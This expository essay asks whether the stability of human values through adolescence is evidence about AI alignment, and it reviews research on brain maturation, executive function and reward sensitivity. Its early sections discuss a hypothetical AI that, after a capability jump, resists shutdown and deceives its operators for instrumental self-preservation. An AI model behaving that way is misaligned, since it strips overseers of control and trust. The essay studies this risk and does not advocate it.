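# Adolescence and the stability of human values

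## The claim that growing up preserves values, and the objection from adolescence

Adolescence begins with puberty, around age 10 for many children, and lasts until the late teens or early twenties. Psychologists have long studied how reasoning, motivation and values develop over those years. Their findings also bear on a dispute about AI alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what its designers or users want it to aim at. AI systems can understand, plan and do more and more, and researchers disagree about whether a system that is aligned now would stay aligned after a large gain in capability.

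Some optimists argue that values can survive a large gain in capability because children become vastly more capable as they grow up and seem, on the whole, to go on caring about recognisably similar things. The obvious objection is that adolescence comes in between, and few parents would say that their child wanted the same things at fifteen as at ten.

Values are what a person treats as important across situations. A value is terminal if the person wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. For example, a student may want good marks only to get into university.

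### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, has long defended the pessimistic view. His colleague Nate Soares summarized it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) as the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that they carry over further from training to new situations.

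Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and other simulated worlds. Training goes well. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in plain English, let certain characters remove them from the game, do not strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas as competently as they answer anything else. Then one of them begins to reason well in fields far from anything in its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". He expects its skills to carry over to these fields but its good behaviour not to, so it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when deception helps.

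Soares reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking because accurate thinking has a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic lies behind every fact about counting apples. He compares this structure to a well that learning systems slide into. But it doesn't determine what a system uses its competence for, and nothing of comparable strength pulls the system's objective toward the one its designers intended. Almost any objective also gives a capable system practical reasons to stay in existence, and those reasons work against a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

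His example, like Yudkowsky's, is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and our ancestors spread theirs by eating and mating out of hunger and pleasure. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they still ate and mated for those reasons rather than to reproduce, and they invented condoms.

The human drives in this story do not change. People still like good food after they learn what hunger is for, and Soares notes that they are not tempted to rewire themselves. An agent can therefore keep its values unchanged as it becomes far more capable and still be misaligned, because those values were slightly wrong from the start. Proof that people keep their values as they grow up would not bear on this half of his argument, only on the half in which new reasoning overrides habits from training. That second half is closer to value drift, meaning change in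 an agent's values over time that the agent did not choose.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, restates the asymmetry in terms of error correction. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. It will discover the error when code that depends on the answer fails or a simulated bridge behaves wrongly, and it can trace the fault. Now suppose that training meant to instil kindness also left the model with a taste for making people dependent on it. No failed calculation exposes that taste as a mistake. The model may come to dislike either the taste or the kindness, and which one it revises depends on what it already values. Similarly, a student whose adrenaline spikes in a mathematics test tries to calm down in order to pass, but people feel no particular need to close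 the gap between their desire for sex and its reproductive use. On this account, a maturing mind might well revise its values, but nothing outside the mind steers the revision toward what its teachers hoped for.

### The reply from human development

Soares called natural selection the only real example we can observe of intelligence developing. In the first comment on the essay, a reader asked whether raising a child would count as another.

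Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human ability had causes specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learns through billions of small steps, but that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly shifts the mix of traits in the next generation. When humans began to pass on knowledge through culture, much less of it was lost, and their abilities rose sharply. AI training doesn't lose learning in this way, so Pope thinks the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump in machines.

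Pope makes a parallel argument about values. Evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through genes that specify a way of learning and some brain circuits that respond to reward. Each person's values then develop from these and from that person's experiences. AI training adjusts the system's cognition directly, as learning does in a person, so he considers a human life a closer comparison than evolution. Researchers can also observe billions of human lives today, whereas the human species evolved only once. In addition, no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who valued it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, has made much the same comparison in more detail.

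Pope, the main advocate of the human comparison, once gave rough weights to the evidence on how training shapes an AI's inner goals. He gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution, and the rest to sources such as economics and current machine learning. He later added that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" toward machine learning, so he relies on the human comparison less than he did.

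Pope words his claim about stability carefully, writing that "higher capabilities alone do not automatically render inner values completely alien". He thinks that if a person who likes dogs had great power over the future, it would very probably still include dogs. He allows that the result depends on who the person is, and that reckless self-modification would end badly for many people. The example does not require the dog lover's values to have stayed the same between the ages of 10 and 20.

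Alex Turner, who worked with Pope, makes a broader argument that relies even less on stability. Some people care about real objects such as diamonds, so some mechanism must produce that caring. Turner wants alignment researchers to find out how it works before they theorise about idealised machines. One critic answered that human values are not particularly stable. The critic said that people are merely limited, and that if they could modify themselves at will, the parts of them that are now stable would change. Turner replied by asking whether any part of his argument depended on stability.

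The case for studying how values form mostly does not depend on whether those values last. But later in the same exchange, Turner said that humans cope well with shifts in their picture of the world, so he does hold a view on whether values last. The critic's counter-example was contraception. People once seemed to value sex and having children together, then many kept the sex and stopped having children. In hindsight, they say the part they kept was what they had truly valued.

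The boldest claim for stability comes from an offhand comment in a May 2026 forum thread, beneath an essay arguing that growing intelligence reshapes an agent's goals. The commenter wrote that humans keep their goals across ontologies "super easily". (An ontology is the set of basic things a mind takes the world to contain.) The commenter observed that physics undergraduates do not usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another participant objected that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals a great deal. This participant held that larger increases in intelligence bring more shifts of ontology, and that some of those shifts will change an agent's goals.

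The commenter answered by narrowing the claim. A physics course gives students a new picture of the world without making them much more intelligent, so the example tests how new beliefs affect values but is weak evidence about the effect of greater intelligence. The commenter also raised the possibility that a very large gain in intelligence could separately change both people's picture of the world and their values, which is close to what an objector would say about adolescence.

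Beren Millidge goes further than any of them and turns Soares's phrase around. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) rests on the idea that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Three of his five reasons come from machines and mathematics:

- The reward model, the component that scores a system's behaviour in training, is often a small addition to a much larger network and works well anyway.
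- A system unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and will mostly do fine, whereas no such simple rule tells it how to act under uncertainty.
- Checking a proof is in general easier than finding one.

The other two come from people. Millidge thinks that when adults go wrong, it is usually because they do not know what they want or cannot get it, and rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. Young children know very well what they want, and they notice when even an unfamiliar situation falls short of it, long before they can do much about it.

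The observation about children seems right, but it concerns which of two abilities develops first. A four-year-old who knows firmly what she wants may want something else at fourteen. The argument about machines would not persuade Soares either, since he had already said that skill at moral questions would not reassure him. He doubts whether a system will act on the answers. Millidge still lists value drift as one way misaligned systems might arise.

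None of these writers claims outright that children keep their values into adulthood. The closest examples, Pope's dog lover and the physics students, both start with adults. The general claim that humans keep their values as they grow up and become far more capable is an extrapolation from such cases, and it is most open to challenge when applied to adolescence.

### The objection in four premises

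Stated in full, the objection from adolescence has four premises.

1. Reasoning improves greatly in adolescence.
2. Values change substantially in the same years.
3. The two changes are causally linked: better reasoning produces at least a good part of the change in values.
4. The same link would hold in an AI system as its capabilities grew.

If all four are true, a large gain in an AI system's capabilities is likely to disturb its goals, and the human example is a reason for worry rather than reassurance.

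If reasoning improves only a little after about age 10, adolescence is a poor test of how gains in capability affect values, and a teenager's new wants are not evidence about it. This would do little to help people who claim that growing up preserves values, because they could no longer use adolescence as an example either. They would have to rely on early childhood, when a child has fewer settled values to preserve.

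If reasoning improves during adolescence but values barely change, the objection fails. Adolescence would then support the claim that growing up preserves values, because a person's abilities would have grown a lot while their goals stayed much the same.

Teenagers' values and reasoning might also both change, but for separate reasons. Hormones, a new school and the approach of adult life could all alter what a teenager wants, even if better reasoning played no part. It would still be false that people keep their values as they grow up, so nobody could cite growing up as reassuring evidence that values survive gains in capability. But the objector could no longer use adolescence to show that such gains disturb values.

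The inference from people to machines can also fail, in which case the objection is true of teenagers but doesn't apply to AI. But anyone who rejects the inference because people and AI systems are too different must also give up the hopeful argument from human development. A narrower reason would leave the hopeful argument intact. Perhaps, for example, the link between reasoning and values depends on puberty, which no AI system goes through.

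The objection from adolescence has two versions. The modest version is that growing up is not an example of preserved values, and it depends only on the premises about reasoning and about values. The ambitious version is that capability gains tend to change what an agent wants, in machines as in people. It depends on all four premises, and the causal premise is by far the hardest to establish because almost everything about a young person changes at once.

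### New drives, new priorities, new means

"Values change" can describe three different events. A thirteen-year-old who starts to feel sexual attraction has a drive that was absent or nearly absent at nine. A girl who wanted approval from both her parents and her friends at nine, and still wants both at fourteen but now puts her friends first, has the same values in a new order. A boy who used to seek admiration through his football stickers and now seeks it through an electric guitar has changed only the means.

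These changes don't all fit the causal premise equally well. Better reasoning will obviously turn up new means, since finding means is much of what reasoning is for, but new means are the shallowest change in values. A new sexual drive is the most dramatic change, and it is hard to see how better reasoning could produce one. New priorities fall somewhere in between. A teenager who thinks further ahead may notice a conflict between two things she cares about that she never saw as a child, and have to choose. We would need evidence to tell whether that happens often, or whether priorities shift for other reasons.

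New means to an old goal can still be harmful, however. The system in Soares's story learns to resist shutdown, perhaps only because it has worked out that staying switched on serves the terminal goal it already had. For its designers, that would be a failure of alignment even though its terminal values have not changed. Parents face something similar when a teenager stops obeying them because he has found a better way to get what he always wanted.

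Real cases are harder to sort into these kinds than simple examples suggest. Contraception looks like a new means if pleasure was always the goal, and like the loss of a value if people had wanted children for their own sake. The people themselves may not have known which of these they valued terminally. Whether a change was chosen also matters. Nobody chooses puberty, so the wants it brings fit the definition of value drift, and the writer Stuart Armstrong has remarked that pre-adolescents might refuse adolescence if they could.

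### What stability means in the studies

Psychologists cannot observe a terminal value directly, so they mostly ask people how important various things are to them, and ask again some years later. They can judge whether the answers were stable in at least three ways, which can give different results.

Five invented people rate the importance of independence from 1 to 10, first at age 12 and then at 18. The table shows two ways the later ratings might come out.

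| | Age 12 | Age 18, if everyone rises | Age 18, if places shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Ema | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation with age 12 | | 1.0 | 0 |

Mean-level change is a shift in a group's average score between two ages. Suppose five people have an average score of 4 at the first age. If everyone's score rises by 2, the average goes up to 6. If four of them instead swap scores, so that each gives a different answer than before, the average stays at 4, and a researcher who looked only at averages would report no change.

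Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another, measured as a correlation between earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1.0 means that the later scores rise in a perfect straight line with the earlier ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. If everyone's score rises by two points, the correlation is 1.0 because Ana is still lowest, Ema is still highest, and the gaps between people are the same, even though independence has become more important to all five.

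Ipsative stability is how far one person's own ordering of values stays the same. Suppose the five people in the example also rate safety, and at 12 each rates it one point above independence, so that Ana gives safety a 3 and Ema gives it a 7. Their safety ratings are the same at 18. In the case where everyone's independence rating rises, independence now ranks above safety for all five. The rank-order correlation is 1.0 for both values, yet each person's ordering of the two has reversed. With ten values instead of two, researchers usually correlate a person's whole profile at one age with the same person's profile at the other.

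A high rank-order correlation is therefore weak evidence that growing up preserves values. It shows that people who cared more than their peers about something still do, but the whole group may have moved. A flat average can also mislead, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The question about AI is whether one agent keeps its own aims after a gain in capability, and ipsative stability comes closest to measuring that. It can still miss a change. If all of Ana's ratings rose by the same amount, everything would matter more to her than before, but the order of her values would stay the same. It also can't detect a new drive that the questionnaire didn't cover.

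## How the brain and reasoning mature in adolescence

The objection from adolescence assumes that reasoning improves greatly in the teenage years. Ability tests provide the direct evidence for this, but popular accounts usually begin with the brain, whose structure keeps changing long after it has nearly reached its full size. It is much less clear how far these changes explain how teenagers think, let alone what they want.

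### Pruning, myelin and grey matter

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Young children have far more synapses than adults. Connections that experience strengthens tend to survive, while weak or redundant ones disappear in a process neuroscientists call pruning. Luciana (2013), in *Adolescent brain development in normality and psychopathology*, describes pruning as an advance because neurons come to communicate more efficiently, though the brain loses some flexibility.

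In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's branches where many synapses sit, in tissue from people who had died at ages from birth to 91. The tissue came from a part of the prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead) that helps with planning. Spine density peaked in childhood at two to three times the adult level. It began to fall between ages 7 and 9 on some branches and not until 17 on others, and it settled at the adult level only around age 30. For decades, the standard timetable had synaptic pruning finished by early adolescence. Its main source was the work of Peter Huttenlocher and his colleagues, who had only one brain from anyone aged between 15 and 32.

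Their sample was also small. Only 11 of the brains came from people between 15 months and 28 years old, which is enough to show that pruning continues into the twenties but not how fast it happens at 13 or 16. In *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*, Catts, Fung and colleagues (2013) argued that the influential theory that excessive teenage pruning causes schizophrenia relied on inaccurately extrapolated synapse counts.

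While synapses disappear, support cells wrap many of the long fibres between neurons in myelin, a fatty sheath that makes signals travel faster. Tissue rich in these fibres is called white matter because it looks pale. Grey matter holds the cell bodies, their branches and most of the synapses. MRI scans can distinguish the two, and *Brain volume abnormalities and clinical outcomes following paediatric traumatic brain injury* charts both in more than 1,200 scans of people aged 8 to 22, as a baseline for its study of head injuries. Adjusted for growth in head size, white matter volume rose by about 9 per cent between the ages of 8 and 20, and grey matter volume fell by 17 per cent.

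Such scans cannot show synapses, so pruning is only one possible reason for the fall in grey matter. Another is that myelin spreads into the deepest layers of the cortex, which makes tissue that used to look grey start to look white.

Brain regions mature at different times. In early MRI studies that Luciana reviews, frontal grey matter peaked at about 11 in girls and 12 in boys, but grey matter in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head, peaked at 16. According to *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers*, the most highly connected regions of the cortex mature late and continue to gain myelin through adolescence and early adulthood. Most of these hubs lie in areas that combine information from several senses and from memory, so complex reasoning plausibly continues to improve in the same years. However, *White matter microstructure and macrostructure brain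 charts across the human lifespan*, which uses 26,199 scans of people aged 0 to 100, shows that white matter changes fastest early in life and more slowly by the teenage years.

### Rewiring across the whole brain

*Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) addresses how these local changes alter the brain's wiring as a whole. The study gathered 4,216 scans from nine datasets and analysed 3,802 of them, one each from neurotypical people between birth and age 90. The scans track the movement of water, which diffuses more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can use this movement to reconstruct the fibres' routes.

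The researchers divided each brain into 90 regions and treated it as a network, with regions as points and fibre bundles as links. In each brain they kept only the strongest links, equal in number to 10 per cent of all possible links, so that a network would not look better organised merely because it had more of them. Then they calculated 12 measures of organisation. To calculate the simplest form of one measure, global efficiency, you find the shortest route between each pair of regions, divide 1 by its length, and average the results. A directly linked pair contributes 1, and a pair four links apart contributes a quarter. Another measure, modularity, is high when the network splits cleanly into separate clusters.

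Eleven of the 12 measures changed with age. To find the ages at which the overall pattern changed direction, Mousley and her colleagues used an algorithm called UMAP to compress the expected values of these 11 measures at each age into three dimensions, keeping ages with similar networks close together. They then fitted a smooth curve through the ages and marked the points where it turned. Because UMAP's output depends heavily on its settings, they repeated this with 968 combinations of settings. The most common turning points were at about ages 9 (241 times), 32 (97 times), 66 (44 times) and 83 (111 times).

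Global efficiency fell slightly with age up to 9, rose from 9 to 32, and then fell again. Modularity fell between 9 and 32 and rose afterwards. Taking several analyses together, the researchers judged the turning point at 32 the strongest of the four. But the correlation between age and global efficiency from 9 to 32 was only 0.34, so age accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences between people, and global efficiency measured from a diffusion scan would be a poor way to tell a fifteen-year-old from a twenty-year-old.

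The press treated the result as a new definition of growing up, as in the BBC's *Adolescence lasts into 30s*. Mousley was more careful, saying in the university's announcement, *Scientists identify five ages of the human brain over a lifetime* (Lewsey, 2025), that "adolescent-like changes in brain structure end around the early thirties". Her statement describes the direction in which the brain's wiring changes and doesn't imply that thirty-year-olds are adolescent in any other respect.

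The study found no turning point in the teens, which is its most useful result for the dispute about values. Around the age when puberty begins, the network starts to change in a new direction and continues that way for more than twenty years, so the wiring of a fifteen-year-old is changing in much the same way as that of a twenty-five-year-old. This gives some support to the idea that a new phase starts at about 9, but it doesn't support the idea that the brain goes through an upheaval at 14 that ends by 20.

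The ages are also approximate. Fitting a more or less flexible curve moves the turning points, although those near 10, 30 and 80 remained under most choices of curve. Each person contributed only one scan, so the study compares different people at different ages and can't show that any particular person's brain reached a turning point at 9. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh who was not an author, told the BBC that people will not all go through these changes at the same ages.

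### Inferring wants from brain structure

These measurements don't show what a person's goals are. Global efficiency describes how easily signals can cross the brain, regardless of what the signals are about. Of two fifteen-year-olds with nearly identical networks, one may want to become a nurse and the other a drummer, and either could change her mind next month without a diffusion scan detecting any difference. A person whose grey matter has fallen by 17 per cent may want exactly the same things at 20 as at 8.

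The brain changes during adolescence, so values can't last simply because the brain stays the same. But the findings hardly support the opposite argument, that values change because the brain does. Pruning depends partly on use, so whatever a child already spends her time on may help determine which connections last, and that could entrench her interests as easily as unsettle them. Also, if large-scale rewiring were enough to overturn a person's values, we would expect values to be about as unsettled at 25 as at 15. Changes in the circuits that respond to reward bear more directly on what people want, but researchers still have to check the scans against what people choose.

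Brain structure is also an uncertain guide to ability, so finding out how much better teenagers reason requires testing them. Mousley and colleagues cite earlier work showing that children with more efficient brain networks tend to score higher on intelligence tests. But Luciana points out that many researchers now think it too simple to equate self-control and planning with the frontal lobes. She also reports conflicting findings on whether adolescents activate the prefrontal cortex more or less than adults do on the same task. Petanjek and colleagues note the paradox that people lose more synapses than they form during the years when they learn the most.

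### The growth of executive function

Executive function is the set of mental processes that hold information in mind, block impulses and switch between tasks. The largest study of how it develops in adolescence, *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023), combined four American datasets, with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 23 measures from 17 tasks. In one task, a light appears and the participant has to look away from it. In another, the participant has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Other tasks tested memory for positions or used puzzles that require planning several moves ahead.

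Twenty of the 23 measures changed with age, and nearly all of those followed the same curve. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15, more slowly from 15 to 18, and levelled off between 18 and 20. The researchers expressed the changes in standard deviations, which measure how far scores spread around their average. Between 10 and 15, accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year and speed by about 0.18. Between 18 and 20, accuracy rose by 0.02 a year. On average, more than 95 per cent of the improvement in accuracy between 8 and 35 had happened by 18.

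The improvement was also fairly general. A single score combining people's results on unrelated tasks accounted for about three-quarters of the age differences on a given task. Individual differences in executive function were less general, with one factor explaining only about 22 per cent of the variation in scores. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a Chinese study, suggests that the components of executive function also reorganize with age. Among its participants, blocking impulses, switching tasks and updating memory were three distinct abilities from about 11 to 15, after which the first two merged. Still, the change between 10 and 15 looks more like a broad gain in capability than separate skills that happen to improve together.

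All the tasks in the American datasets were emotionally neutral. In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tried to separate thinking in calm conditions from restraint in exciting ones. They tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Their measures included a short intelligence test, a planning puzzle, a gambling game, a simulated drive through traffic lights, choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, and questions about resisting friends. Cognitive capacity, which they describe as underlying logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to hold back when something is emotional, exciting or risky, did so only after 18.

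*COMING OF AGE*, Icenogle's (2018) doctoral dissertation on the same sample, confirmed that cognitive capacity matures before self-regulation in the United States but listed numerous exceptions among the other ten countries. Some, such as Kenya and Jordan, showed no discernible age pattern on one or both measures. In others, self-regulation reached adult levels before cognitive capacity or at the same age. The tests may have worked less well in some places, or people there may mature on a different schedule, but either way the age of 16 is an average across countries that differ a lot.

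The shape of the curve is better established than the age at which it reaches adult level. One team put that age at 16 and the other at 18 to 20, partly because they used different tests and partly because "adult level" has no fixed meaning. Researchers usually say that people have reached it when their scores no longer differ detectably from those of adults, and a larger sample can detect smaller differences. A gain of 0.02 standard deviations a year would be undetectable in a sample of a few hundred people. *Stuck on the Last* describes a similar disagreement over working memory, which various studies have judged adult-like at 10 or 11, in mid-adolescence, and at about 20.

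### Fluid reasoning and formal operations

Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts, is closer to what the objection means by reasoning. In a typical test, participants see a grid of abstract patterns with one missing and have to work out the rule to choose the missing piece. Catts and colleagues summarize the standard view that fluid reasoning rises rapidly from mid-childhood to early adulthood, while reasoning with acquired knowledge grows gradually and peaks in mid-life.

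The LOGIC study followed a group from early childhood to age 23, and *Intelligence and Verbal Short-Term Memory/Working Memory* reports that growth slowed steadily on all its main measures. Verbal intelligence and working memory did not improve between 18 and 23, but nonverbal intelligence, which is closer to fluid reasoning, did. Another project tested 201 people, aged 5 to 19 at the start, up to three times at intervals of one to two years. *Estimating multivariate longitudinal trajectories using mixed-effects models with crossed random effects* reports that their average scores on pattern grids rose from 21.8 to 26.3 and then 28.7, while the standard deviation shrank from 7.7 to 4.1. Only 70 participants took the third test, so these averages can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The narrower spread could mean that younger children were catching up with older ones, or that the test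 had too few hard questions for the older ones.

Reasoning may not improve smoothly, either. In *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood*, scores on pattern grids rose in two spurts, from ages 8 to 10 and from 13 to 15. Arithmetic reasoning improved mainly between 7 and 11, while algebraic reasoning barely changed in those years and then improved very fast between 11 and 14. The researchers interpret this to mean that children first learn to apply rules and later grasp the principles behind them.

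That idea goes back to Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who argued in *The Growth of Logical Thinking from Childhood to Adolescence* (1955) that a new kind of thought, which they called formal operations, appears at around 11 or 12 and settles by about 15. In their best-known experiment, a child has to find out whether the length of the string, the weight, the height of release or the force of the push determines how fast a pendulum swings. Younger children tend to change several of these at once, so they can't tell which one made the difference. Adolescents more often list the possibilities, vary one while holding the others constant, and conclude that only the string matters. Inhelder and Piaget saw a deeper change behind this: the adolescent treats the actual situation as one of many possible ones and can reason from a premise she doesn't believe.

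Later research weakened the claim. Zhe Chen and David Klahr showed in 1999 that children aged 7 to 10 could learn to vary one thing at a time when taught how, and Catts and colleagues note that even three-year-olds can solve simple reasoning problems. Many adults, meanwhile, fail formal problems when the content is unfamiliar. In 1972 Piaget revised the theory, allowing that people might not reach formal operations until between 15 and 20, and might do so in different fields depending on their aptitudes and occupations. A mechanic, for example, might reason formally about engines but not about a school physics problem.

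Most teenagers get better at systematic and hypothetical thinking, but gradually, unevenly and with a good deal of help from teaching. Little in the later evidence suggests that a wholly new faculty appears at 12. Piaget's theory therefore gives weaker support than it once did to the idea that adolescence overturns values because the adolescent mind works on different principles from the child's.

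### Childhood and adolescence compared

Gains during adolescence may be real but smaller than earlier ones. The executive function data can't show whether this is so, because they begin at age 8. School tests cover the earlier years, and in 2008 the American researchers Howard Bloom, Carolyn Hill and colleagues used the national norms of seven reading tests to calculate how much the average pupil gains from one spring to the next.

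A year's growth is measured as the average score for one grade minus the average for the grade below, divided by the standard deviation of pupils within a grade. A result of 1 means that a year's growth equals the gap between an average pupil and one at about the 84th percentile of the same grade. The ages in the table are approximate because the norms are given by grade.

| Age | Gain in reading | Age | Gain in reading |
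|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 1.52 | 12 to 13 | 0.23 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.97 | 13 to 14 | 0.26 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.60 | 14 to 15 | 0.24 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.36 | 15 to 16 | 0.19 |
| Total | 3.45 | Total | 0.92 |
| Average per year | 0.86 | Average per year | 0.23 |

By this measure, children gain almost four times as much per year between ages 6 and 10 as between 12 and 16. In mathematics the ratio is a little over three. The first year exaggerates the contrast in reading, because many six-year-olds are just starting to learn to read. Without that year, the childhood average falls to 0.64, still nearly three times the adolescent figure, and even the slowest childhood year in the table shows a larger gain than any teenage year.

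Reading and mathematics tests measure schooling as well as reasoning, so the ratio for fluid reasoning could differ. I expect it to be in the same direction because growth slowed so steadily in the LOGIC study, although a spurt at 13 to 15 might narrow the gap for a while.

Standard deviations also have a weakness as a unit. If pupils' scores spread out as they get older, the same amount of progress comes to fewer standard deviations. Because the unit depends on the spread of scores, the table isn't directly comparable with the figure of 0.14 a year from Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues. They divided by the spread in each whole dataset, children and adults together, which is wider than the spread within a single age and so makes each year's growth look smaller.

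Reasoning, then, probably improves less in adolescence than in earlier childhood, but the gain is still substantial. A total of 0.92 standard deviations puts the average sixteen-year-old above roughly four-fifths of twelve-year-olds, and on most of these tests it is the last big improvement that people make. The premise that reasoning improves greatly in adolescence holds if "greatly" means this much, but not if it means that a teenager's reasoning changes more than a young child's. If larger gains in reasoning disturbed a person's values more, the years from 6 to 10 should disturb them more than adolescence does.

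### What the tests leave out

Test scores place people relative to one another, and a difference of one standard deviation does not correspond to a fixed difference in what a person can get done. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A child who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole plan about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If she improves to 95 per cent on each step, she completes it about 60 per cent of the time. Her score on a test of single steps would rise by only five percentage points, while her success rate on the ten-step plan would rise by almost three-quarters. A large gain on a test can also bring little practical benefit, as when someone gets much better at a puzzle that resembles nothing else in life.

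Tests of fluid reasoning also leave out knowledge on purpose. A sixteen-year-old who has learned how contracts, infections or train timetables work can solve problems that a cleverer ten-year-old can't. Knowledge and fluid reasoning develop on different timetables. *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015), which combined data from 48,537 online participants with the norms of standard tests, found that different abilities peak at very different ages. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* separates the effects of age and physical maturity by comparing adolescents of the same age whose skeletons had matured at different rates. Those with more mature bones had better working memory and processed information faster, but verbal ability was better in older adolescents, regardless of bone maturity.

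Abstract thinking lets a person apply one idea to many situations. A child who understands that her brother got a bigger slice can complain about the slice. Once she has a general idea of fairness, she can apply it to wages, school rules and her own conduct. This may show up on a test as only a few more correct answers, but it lets her ask many questions that she could not have asked before.

Over the same few years, many teenagers also become more independent. They begin to travel alone, earn money, choose their own company and keep things from their parents. Capability includes what someone can do as well as what they can understand, so the step from 12 to 16 may be much larger than the table suggests. But part of that gain comes from permission. If a country lowered its driving age to 16, its sixteen-year-olds would be able to do more but would reason no better. Some teenagers also can't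 use as much of their ability at a party as in a quiet room, if Icenogle and colleagues are right about restraint. An objector who counts independence as part of the gain can claim a bigger jump in adolescence, but must then show that any change in values came from better reasoning rather than from new freedom.

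## Reward sensitivity and risk taking

Adolescents take more risks than children or adults with alcohol, cars and the law. Many researchers attribute this to reward sensitivity, meaning how strongly a person, or a brain region, responds to a reward of a given size. If adolescents are more sensitive to rewards, that would seem to give a biological basis to the premise that values change substantially in adolescence. Risk taking alone does not establish such a change, because people also take risks when they expect to get away with them or choose carelessly, and neither involves a change in what they want.

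### The dual systems model

The best-known account of adolescent risk taking is the dual systems model. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) traces the behaviour to two brain systems that develop on different timetables. One handles emotion and reward. It lies mainly in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards and to cues that predict them, and in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. The other supports self-control and lies mainly in the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal lobes and the anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the brain's inner surface. The reward system becomes more reactive early in adolescence, while self-control matures slowly. Risk taking peaks when the reward system is already highly reactive but self-control is still weak.

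Some anatomical evidence fits this order of events. According to *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to value-based learning in adolescence*, a 2025 review, the fibres that carry dopamine (a chemical messenger involved in motivation) to the ventral striatum mature before its connections with the cortex do.

BJ Casey and her colleagues proposed the maturational imbalance model, a close variant of the dual systems model. *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* contrasts the two models' predictions for the end of adolescence. In the dual systems model, control ends up clearly stronger than the pull of novelty and reward, whereas in Casey's model the two end up about equally strong. The difference matters for the stability of values. If the pull of reward falls back in the twenties, the teenager's heightened appetite was temporary, but if it stays high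 and control catches up, the adult still wants what the teenager wanted and has learned to hold back.

### Scanner tasks and questionnaires

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. Researchers scan people while they play for small prizes, usually in one of two games.

In a gambling task, the player guesses heads or tails and then learns whether she has won or lost. Skill plays no part, so the scan captures her response to the result. In the monetary incentive delay task, a cue shows the player what is at stake, and after a few seconds she has to press a button quickly when a target appears. The wait lets researchers study anticipation separately from the response to the result. *A prospective investigation of youth alcohol experimentation and reward responsivity* describes a version in which the player can gain or lose 20 cents or 5 dollars,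 or has no money at stake.

In both games, the reported figure is a difference between two conditions, such as winning minus losing. A larger difference could mean a stronger response to wins or a weaker response to losses, and the difference alone doesn't show which.

Questionnaires ask people directly about their sensitivity to rewards. The Behavioral Activation System scales have 13 statements, which people rate from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They give separate scores for drive (how hard someone pursues a goal), fun seeking, and how strongly good things affect the person. Other questionnaires measure sensation seeking, the appetite for new and exciting experiences. Researchers can also ask players how much they enjoyed winning.

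### Following the same people over time

Schreuders, Braams and colleagues (2018), in *Contributions of Reward Sensitivity to Ventral Striatum Activity*, used almost all of these measures on the same people. They invited 299 volunteers in Leiden, the Netherlands, aged 8 to 25 at the start, to be scanned three times, two years apart. This produced 693 usable scans of people aged 8 to 29. In the scanner, the volunteers bet on heads or tails for coins worth a few euros in all, and afterwards rated from 0 to 10 how much they had liked winning and losing.

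The researchers concentrated on the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum that studies most often link to reward. The difference between its responses to winning and losing grew through early adolescence, peaked at about 15 and then shrank into the late twenties. The published coefficients, which are rounded to two decimals, imply that this difference was very roughly 15 to 30 per cent smaller five years before and after the peak.

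The other measures followed different courses. In the table, consistency is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a person's results are the same each time and 0 if they are no more alike than different people's results.

| Measure | Course from age 8 to the late twenties | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Response to winning, left accumbens | Peaks at 15.3 | 0.30 |
| Response to winning, right accumbens | Peaks at 15.1 | 0.21 |
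| Enjoyment of winning over losing | Falls steadily | 0.65 |
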